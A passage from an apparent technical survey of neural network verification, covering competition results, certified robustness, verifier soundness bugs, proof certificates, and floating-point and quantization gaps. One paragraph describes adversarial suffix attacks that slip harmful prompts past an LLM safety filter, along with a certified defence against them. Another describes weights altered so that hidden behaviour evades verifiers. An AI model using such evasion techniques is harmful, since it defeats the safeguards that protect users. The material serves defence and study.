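Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and described their accuracy as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness:

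| Images and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

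Training for robustness greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the networks trained for changes of 8/255 classify about 57% correctly. The 8/255 networks caused fewer timeouts than the ones trained for 2/255, although their input sets are four times as wide in every dimension. The stricter training probably made them much easier to bound.

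For changes of 2/255, the verifier became the bottleneck. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but it may be more robust. If every image that timed out were robust and correctly classified, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal network. Across all six networks, the runs that timed out took about 35 days of computing.

### Guarantees that scale to larger networks

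Randomized smoothing needs only a network's answers on noisy copies of an input, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and certified 49% accuracy against any change of length up to 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification.

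A length of 0.5 allows a large change to one pixel, but spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it changes each by only about a third of a brightness step. Certifying one image can take 100,000 runs of the network, while a normal prediction takes one. More noise extends the guaranteed distance but obscures the image, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee is only probabilistic and covers the majority vote, not the original network.

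Lipschitz certification gives a deterministic guarantee with very little computation. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance ε changes its output by at most Lε. Murray (2026) describes the check for a classifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. If the score of the chosen class exceeds every other score by more than Lε, where L is now a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two scores, then moving the input by up to ε cannot change the decision.

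Developers calculate L from the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the norms gives a valid constant for the whole network. In the two-neuron network, both matrices have norm √2, so L = 2. The output is 0 at x = 0, so the check proves that it stays below 0.6 for every x within 0.3 of zero. The property actually holds for every x, and the true constant is 1 because the output never changes faster than x does.

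This overestimate tends to grow with depth, so the method works best on networks whose training kept the constant small. Murray certified one such digit classifier on about 95% of 10,000 test images against changes of length up to 0.3. The norms need calculating only once. After that, each input requires one run of the network and a few comparisons, which take milliseconds. According to Murray, recent work has applied Lipschitz certification to models with a billion parameters, about seven times as many as VGG-16.

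Both methods reach this scale by proving only robustness around particular inputs. A property such as φ3 of ACAS Xu does not fit their usual form, because it covers a whole region of flight conditions.

### What has been proved about language models

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, verifies a small classifier that receives its input from a language model. One of its two tasks is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to a chatbot. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The classifier has 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters.

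Each box in the benchmark is the smallest one that contains the vectors for several rewordings of a sentence. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, which turns the sentences into vectors. A proof applies to another rewording only if its vector also falls inside the box, and nobody has proved that it will. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

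Earlier research on text classifiers proved robustness to word substitutions, for example that replacing words in a film review with synonyms does not change whether the network rates it as positive. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and used an understanding of how the networks work to shorten the proofs.

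For full-size language models, the available guarantees mostly come from a procedure built around the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes one such defence. Attackers sometimes add a string of odd-looking tokens, the units of text a model reads, to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. The defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

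The argument holds for a filter of any size because it does not depend on how the filter works. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form. Checking more versions increases the risk of rejecting harmless prompts.

None of these results shows that a chatbot will never give dangerous medical advice. To prove that, a verifier would need a precise definition of dangerous advice as a set of outputs, and would have to cover every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. The abstraction would also have to stay tight through dozens of transformer layers, while the competition's transformers have at most three. Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark containing a model that generates text, though they cite early work by NeuralSAT's developers towards an abstraction for large GPT models.

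## Errors in the verifier and proofs that can be checked independently

A verifier is a large program that often relies on a library for computing bounds and a commercial solver, and an error in any of them can make it report a false property as proved. The method's soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that implements the method usually rounds numbers and may contain bugs.

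### Rounding and bugs

Rounding matters most when a bound is close to the limit. Near 0.6, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer using them stores 0.60000001 and 0.6 as the same number. A verifier whose exact upper bound is 0.60000001 could then accept a limit of 0.6. One such error rarely matters, but computing bounds takes millions of operations, and large weights magnify the errors. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which makes them slightly looser. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but make no such claim for graphics processors.

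Rounding can also lead a complete verifier to declare a network robust when it is not, as Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021).

Coding errors can occur in many parts of a verifier, including the bounding rule for each type of layer, the interface to any outside solver, and the parser for the files that describe the network and the property. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's property format, did not define its syntax precisely, so each team wrote its own parser. The tools therefore differed slightly in what they accepted.

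### Why a false proof is hard to notice

Only a counterexample can show that a reported proof is false, and for hard queries nobody knows whether one exists. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of small vision transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample to contradict them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

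Comparing several verifiers helps only if their errors are independent. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which took the first two places in the 2025 competition, both used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. A bug in that library could make both verifiers give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm it.

### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench supplies the missing ground truth by planting counterexamples during training. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, each to misclassify ten planted inputs. One part of the loss trains the network to get these inputs wrong by a margin of only about 0.01, because larger margins make them easier for attacks to find. The other part trains the network to classify correctly the inputs that attacks have found. Training on the newest attacks alone tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones,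 so the method reuses attacks from the last 300 rounds of training. In a test on four settings without this reuse, no planted counterexample stayed hidden from attacks.

The team then ran much stronger attacks and kept the 206 counterexamples that those attacks failed to find. These counterexamples occupy very small regions. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which can change by up to 0.5, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. A cube extending that far from a counterexample in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the input set.

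Any proof for one of these 206 cases is wrong. With 100 seconds per query, the verifiers gave these numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 cases) | Tanh (18 cases) | Transformers (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
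| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

None of them gave a false proof on the other networks.

The errors on average pooling came from a bug in the auto_LiRPA library. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its inputs and outputs the mean of each window. If the window covers three values and moves one place at a time, the inputs a, b, c and d give the means of (a, b, c) and (b, c, d). The library treated every window as moving by its full width, and it gave no warning when a network's window moved differently. Its developers fixed the bug with the help of the test cases, and the fix went into both verifiers. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

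Passing SoundnessBench is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by having them discard a random share of the new cases after each split. On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%.

The correct answers for SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, are known because its designer knew in advance which formulas had a solution. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimization, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. The 2026 version of SobolBox has a separate mode for yes-or-no inputs, and that mode never reports a proof. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, so testing on them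 could not have revealed the pooling bug.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The competition counts an answer as incorrect if it is a proof that a valid counterexample refutes, or if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. They had found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another, so the second scoring allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The main track produced these numbers of incorrect answers:

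| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | did not enter | 0 |

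Agate's high total is mostly harmless. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and its developer has since fixed it. Anyone who ran one of these counterexamples through the network would have noticed the problem, whereas a user gets no such warning of a false proof.

The choice of scoring rule determined which tool won one of the 2025 benchmarks. NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. Under the exact rule, NNV received credit for all 190 proofs and came first. Under the rule with a tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero.

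The exact rule also gave tools points for proofs of false properties. All 50 properties in that year's version of SoundnessBench were false by design, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The tolerance turned these points into penalties, which account for the whole increase in both tools' totals. The organizers said they would consider using the known answers directly in future.

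A tolerance also causes problems because it changes the property being checked. If the rules let an input lie slightly outside the permitted set, one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a "counterexample" outside that set. The 2026 rules therefore required the input to meet its conditions exactly. A tool still earned its points if its counterexample's output missed the forbidden region by no more than 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample could not count against another tool's proof.

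Vibecheck, the verifier built with an AI programming tool, settled 3,108 instances in 2026, and the judges marked none of its answers wrong. However, the judges can usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so the totals in the table are lower limits. A more reliable check, which both competition reports name as a long-term goal, is to require every "proved" answer to come with a proof that another program can check.

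### Certificates from Farkas' lemma

For linear constraints, such a proof can be a short list of numbers. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction. For example, take

x + 2y ≤ 3 and −2x − 4y ≤ −8.

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 therefore prove that no x and y satisfy both inequalities. Finding multipliers may require a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

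A network is linear only in pieces, so its proof is a tree with one list of multipliers for each case. Take the property that N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) stays below 0.6. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, a violation would require y₂ − y₁ ≤ −0.6. The proof splits on neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is off, then y₁ ≤ 0 and −y₂ ≤ 0. Adding all three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.6.
- If neuron 1 is on, then y₁ − x ≤ 0. Neuron 2 always satisfies x − y₂ ≤ 0.5. Adding these two inequalities to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.1.

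The complete proof consists of one split and six multipliers, all equal to 1. A reader can check it without trusting any verifier.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced proofs of this kind for neural networks, and Marabou can now produce them. The paper's version of the lemma also uses each variable's lower and upper bounds, so the terms don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the constraints are 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −0.5. The exact multipliers are 1/3 and 1. If the solver rounds 1/3 to 0.333, the sum becomes −0.001x ≤ −0.167, which is still impossible because the left side is never below −0.001. The solver can therefore search with rounded numbers, as long as the checker uses exact arithmetic.

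### Checking a proof

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that every split in the verifier's search creates the same split in the proof tree. The checker first confirms that the root of the tree states the original query. It then visits every branch, checks the splits, and tests the multipliers at the end of each branch.

A proof may also contain lemmas, which are bounds the verifier derived along the way. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), multipliers show that a neuron's input is never positive, and a fixed rule then sets the upper bound on its output to zero. The checker accepts only rules from an approved list. If the multipliers for one case fail because of rounding in the solver, Isac and colleagues suggest sending that case to a different solver that produces proofs and inserting its proof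 into the tree.

The main practical problem is the size of the proofs. A linear description of an ACAS Xu network needs about 305 equations, one for each hidden neuron and output. Storing one eight-byte multiplier per equation takes about 2.4 kilobytes for a single case and about 2.4 gigabytes for a million cases. The hardest drone-controller proof mentioned earlier needed more than a billion cases, so even at 100 bytes per case it would take more than 100 gigabytes. Producing proofs also slows the verifier down, because it has to switch off any shortcut for which the proof format has no rule.

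The checker can have bugs too. Isac and colleagues treat theirs as trusted code, which is easier to justify for a short program than for a whole verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reduces the need for this trust by writing the checker in Imandra, a system in which developers can write a program and prove theorems about it. The paper proves the part of Farkas' lemma that covers constraints with no solution, and converts the multipliers from Isac and colleagues' method into the form this theorem uses. Users still have to trust Imandra.

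### Proofs that include an abstraction

Merging neurons could make proofs shorter, but a proof about the resulting abstract network applies to the original only if the merging was valid. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues therefore propose a proof in two parts. The first shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and the second shows that if the abstract network satisfies it, so does the original.

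The second part merges neurons by Ladner and Althoff's method, which replaces them with an interval. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the network's output. The abstract network leaves out all three and adds this interval to the output. A program checks this step by recomputing the interval and confirming that the remaining weights match those in the original network. Marabou can handle the interval as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input that varies within the interval.

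The method first verifies the abstract network without recording a proof, refining it as often as necessary. It produces the two-part proof only once an abstraction has succeeded, so any fast verifier can search for that abstraction. As of 2025, the team expected smaller proofs but had not implemented the method or measured their size.

### Verification inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, usually with a small core that users have to trust. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to define, train, run and verify networks. Two members of the team, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the development of α,β-CROWN. TorchLean can check linear bounds computed by an outside verifier, so a bug in that verifier can leave the user without an answer but cannot make a false answer pass the check.

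TorchLean uses the same definition of a network to run it and to prove things about it. This addresses mistakes like the one in auto_LiRPA, where the verifier analysed a different pooling layer from the one in the network. George and colleagues point out that a certificate for the wrong padding rule, for instance, is still valid, but for a different computation. The proofs don't cover TorchLean's fast routines for graphics processors. Lean calls these through a marked interface, and users have to trust that they compute the network as defined.

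Other projects prove that part of a verifier is correct instead of producing a separate proof for every answer. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, did this for VeRAPAk, a verifier that mainly searches for violations. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to model the component that divides up the problem and to prove that it works correctly and always finishes. The proof doesn't cover the routines that examine each piece, because users can swap them, so a faulty routine could still produce a wrong answer.

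All these approaches also depend on the files that state the problem. If a parser misreads the property, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave the property format a precise syntax and meaning, which the first version lacked. The network is stored in a separate format, ONNX, whose description is informal and keeps changing. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore specifies what a network format must provide, but leaves that format to define what each layer computes.

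## Differences between the network that is proved and the program that runs

Even a proof that an independent program has checked usually applies to the real-arithmetic model, which is the network computed with exact numbers. The deployed program rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a different function. The difference is tiny in most networks, but someone who controls the weights can make it large without affecting the proof.

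### How the order of a sum changes its result

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only even ones just above that. If the computer rounds down, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, so

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1,

when it works from left to right. In exact arithmetic, both are 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

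Each neuron sums its weighted inputs, but the file that stores the network does not specify the order of addition. A graphics processor may split a long sum among many units and then add the partial results. *TAO* (2025) also lists scheduling and the merging of several operations into one routine as reasons the same network gives different outputs on different systems. Some software makes every run identical, but it is slower and takes more engineering work.

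Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. The exact function always rises with x, but in single precision the input 15 gives 0.9375 and the larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

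This explains why some counterexamples in the 2025 verification competition violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier years. If an output must not exceed 0.6 and its exact value is very close to 0.6, one machine may compute 0.60000002 and another 0.59999996. For 2026, the organizers fixed the software version, the machine and the tolerance used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these choices make the verdicts repeatable but cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

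### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that verifiers should target the deployed program. They write the exact network as f(x; θ), where θ contains the weights and biases, and the deployed network as r(x; θ, E). The environment E includes the number format, the hardware, the software's optimizations, the order of operations and any randomness in them. If the order can vary from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all possible outputs.

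Suppose the property is written so that safe outputs are never negative. An ordinary verifier proves that f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set. A proof about the deployed network has to show that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; θ, E) and every x in the input set that the number format can represent.

A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for f, and practically sound if they hold for r. Removing all of the verifier's own rounding errors, discussed in the previous section, ensures only theoretical soundness.

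Many verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and one might expect the resulting intervals to cover the program's rounding too. They do if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of operations as the program. If the order differs, they may not. Slides by Continental (2026), a company that works with the team's university, illustrate this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1:

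| Order | Computed result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

When summing 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision, a verifier that adds the two ones first makes no rounding error, so its interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2. A program that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time returns 2⁵³, which lies outside that interval. Szász and colleagues prove that if a program may add numbers in any order, the verifier's interval will miss a possible result for some input and some order. Verifiers that use zonotopes or linear bounds have the same weakness, because they must also add numbers in some order.

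Checking every order is impractical, since there are about 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Sorting the numbers by size does not always produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a known, unchanging order, to be sound in practice. Continental's slides list, as upcoming work, an algorithm that can handle changes of order.

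To show that the problem goes beyond borderline cases, the team altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the environment in which it ran. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another showed the same difference in accuracy between processing images one at a time and ten at a time on a graphics processor. The team then tested ten verifier configurations, including several of β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN is built, and each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four altered networks.

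One of the networks that all the verifiers missed never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it had no practical effect there. An attacker must also control the weights and know something about where the network will run. The attack is therefore less of a threat to a developer who trains a network in-house than to one who downloads a network and relies on a proof of its safety.

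### Bounding the rounding error separately

Murray tested whether ordinary networks are affected too, using the Lipschitz check described earlier, which requires the best score to lead every other score by more than Lε. L is usually an overestimate, so the required lead is larger than necessary, which might make up for rounding errors. Murray's certifier was formally verified and computed in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

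For three normally trained image classifiers in single precision, Murray's search found false certificates only at radii ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from the certified test images found no image that the program classified differently.

Murray then altered the MNIST digit classifier so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger but the function it computes in exact arithmetic hardly changed. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, the search found another image within the radius that the program classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The search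 can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

A larger L cannot solve this problem, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed step however close the inputs are. Murray instead keeps L for the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. Let m(x) be the exact lead over another class and m̂(x) the lead that the program computes. If E₁ bounds the difference between them at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x, then for any such input x′,

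m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

If the last expression is positive for every other class, the program's decision cannot change. For example, with a computed lead of 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the exact check passes by a margin of 0.2. Two rounding bounds of 0.00001 each reduce the margin to 0.19998, so the new check passes too. If each bound were 10, the new check would fail. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found.

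To compute the bounds, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The new error in a sum of n products is at most

γₙ × (the sum of the products' absolute values), with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

plus a negligible term for extremely small numbers. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The formula is valid for any order of addition. Applied to the two additions in the table above, with u = 2⁻⁵³, it allows an error of just over 2, enough to cover both computed results. A verifier can therefore allow for an unknown order without trying every possibility, but its bounds become looser.

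The table shows how many test inputs Murray could still certify in single precision. The last column gives the results when the developer also runs the network in double precision before deployment and uses measurements from that run to tighten the bounds.

| Data | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
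| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the input relative to the allowed change, a ratio of about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the dataset with 62 classes of characters. Larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, and a smaller allowed change leaves less room for them. The size of the network is not the cause, because the network for the characters has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point.

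Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs the method could certify in double precision, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could not certify any. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes up to about three minutes for each network.

Murray's theorems assume standard rounding and activation functions that add no rounding error of their own, such as ReLU. They do not cover merged operations or special-purpose hardware. Even common software can violate the assumptions. TensorFlow replaces the tiniest single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a simple NumPy program instead.

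### When rounding matters

For a normally trained network in single or double precision, rounding rarely matters if the property holds by a reasonable margin. For example, the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) meets its limit of 0.6 with a margin of 0.1. Rounding in single precision changes its output by less than 10⁻⁷, which is less than a millionth of the margin.

The margin can be much smaller when a complete verifier proves the tightest limit it can, or finds the largest radius at which a network is robust. A developer can then prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.599 instead of 0.6, and separately show that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001. Both steps are necessary. In Murray's altered networks, the exact margins were almost the same as before, and a developer could not tell from them or from the test accuracy how large the rounding errors had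 become.

### Quantized networks

Small devices often run a quantized network, whose weights and intermediate values are rounded to a few bits to save memory and energy. This can change the network far more than ordinary rounding. Suppose a developer stores the weights and biases of N in three bits, as multiples of 1/3. The bias of −0.5 lies halfway between −1/3 and −2/3. If it becomes −2/3, the maximum output rises to 0.667, which exceeds the limit of 0.6. With four bits and multiples of 1/7, the bias becomes −4/7 and the maximum is 0.571, so the property still holds.

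A developer can verify the quantized network directly or bound how far its output can differ from the original's. In the four-bit version, the difference is at most 0.071, which is less than the original margin of 0.1, so the original proof still applies. In the three-bit version, the difference can reach 0.167, which is too large for that proof to apply. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to bound such differences. It cites QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same purpose, and QVIP, which verifies quantized networks by integer programming.

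Verifying a quantized network directly is no harder in the worst case than verifying the exact network, if the property consists of linear inequalities. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that both problems are NP-complete. A counterexample for a quantized network is a short list of numbers that anyone can check by running the network.

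In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues showed that a version of the verification problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The result gave many readers the impression that quantization itself makes verification harder, but this version of the problem allows properties about individual bits and treats the number of bits as part of the input. Seven digits are enough to specify a format with a million bits, and each number in a counterexample would then be a million bits long. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. It may be even harder for general floating-point numbers.

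These results matter little for an 8-bit chip, because its format is known in advance. If the network is already stored in a given format, verifying even properties of individual bits is only NP-complete.

Fixed-point arithmetic also prevents the order of additions from changing the result. Computers store fixed-point numbers as integers, and integer addition is exact as long as the total does not overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses integers to make a network's output repeatable. For each component, it runs the integer version and a floating-point version on the same test input, measures the difference, and confirms that a second run gives an identical integer result. But agreement on one input does not show that a proof about the floating-point network holds for the integer version, so a verifier would still have to examine the integer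 version.

Special hardware might reduce the need to choose between precision and speed. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) reports that quantization errors in tests on image classifiers were rare and hard to predict, but serious. It proposes computing the leading digits of each number first and stopping once the next step has enough information. For example, the sign of a ReLU's input is enough to decide whether the ReLU is on.

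In one network, the first block of digits settled 99.6% of the 5.29 million comparisons in convolutional layers, and none needed more than two blocks. In max-pooling layers, 18.3% of comparisons needed more than one block, and some needed up to 1,151 when the two values were exactly equal. The software version works but has significant overhead, and the hardware is still under development.

### Changes after the proof

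Developers usually train a network in one software package and export it to the ONNX format for the verifier, so the proof concerns the converted network. ONNX describes its operations only informally, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that some descriptions refer readers to other software for details. If the program that runs does not use the same file, or interprets it differently, the proof may not apply to that program. An ONNX working group has begun to define a version of the format for safety-related systems.

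The most direct solution would be to verify the program's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so more than a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, can also give slightly different results in different C libraries, but supplying the verifiers with explicit code for these functions hardly helped.

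A proof about source code still depends on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. If a developer allows the compiler to reorder additions for speed, the machine may perform a different calculation from the one in the proof. The developer can forbid such changes or verify the compiled program, and should check again after changing the compiler or the processor.

Retraining changes the weights and so produces a new network. The old proof does not cover this network, even if its accuracy has improved, so the developer has to verify it. A developer might instead want to prove that the new network stays close to the old one, but a property written in the first version of the VNN-LIB format could refer to only one network. One workaround is to join the two networks into a single network whose output is their difference.

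Kushner and colleagues note that radiation or a deliberate attack can also change a network's weights by flipping bits in the memory of a small device. In single precision, flipping the last bit of the weight 0.5 changes it by 6 × 10⁻⁸, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer limits the change, because one flipped bit can shift the stored value by at most 128 steps. If the weights range from −1 to 1, that is a change of about 1, which may still be enough to alter a decision.

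A checksum, a short code calculated from the stored weights, can detect such a change before the network runs, but it cannot detect a fault that occurs during the network's calculations. For those faults, Kushner and colleagues propose hardware that keeps three copies of the most significant bits, so that two correct copies can override a damaged one.

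## From a property of the network to the safety of the system

A car or aircraft can crash even if its neural network satisfies its property exactly on the hardware that runs it. The property may leave out inputs that matter, and a series of decisions that each look acceptable may end in a collision. Even a proof about the whole machine depends on a description of its surroundings, which can be wrong or go out of date.

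### Requirements without a formula

The developer of a self-driving car would like to prove that a network recognizes every pedestrian, but a verifier needs the input condition as a formula over pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues write that a property should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation, but these are usually a small part of all possible inputs and usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training example.

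Such regions leave out ordinary changes. Suppose a proof allows each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. If a cloud passes and every pixel becomes 20 steps darker, the new picture is outside the region. The picture also leaves the region if the camera turns by the width of one pixel, because a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall can change by more than 100 steps. A developer can add brightness to the property as one extra variable, which a verifier can handle. But someone has to think of each kind of variation and write it down, and some, such as the change from a person standing at the kerb to a person pushing a bicycle, have no simple formula.

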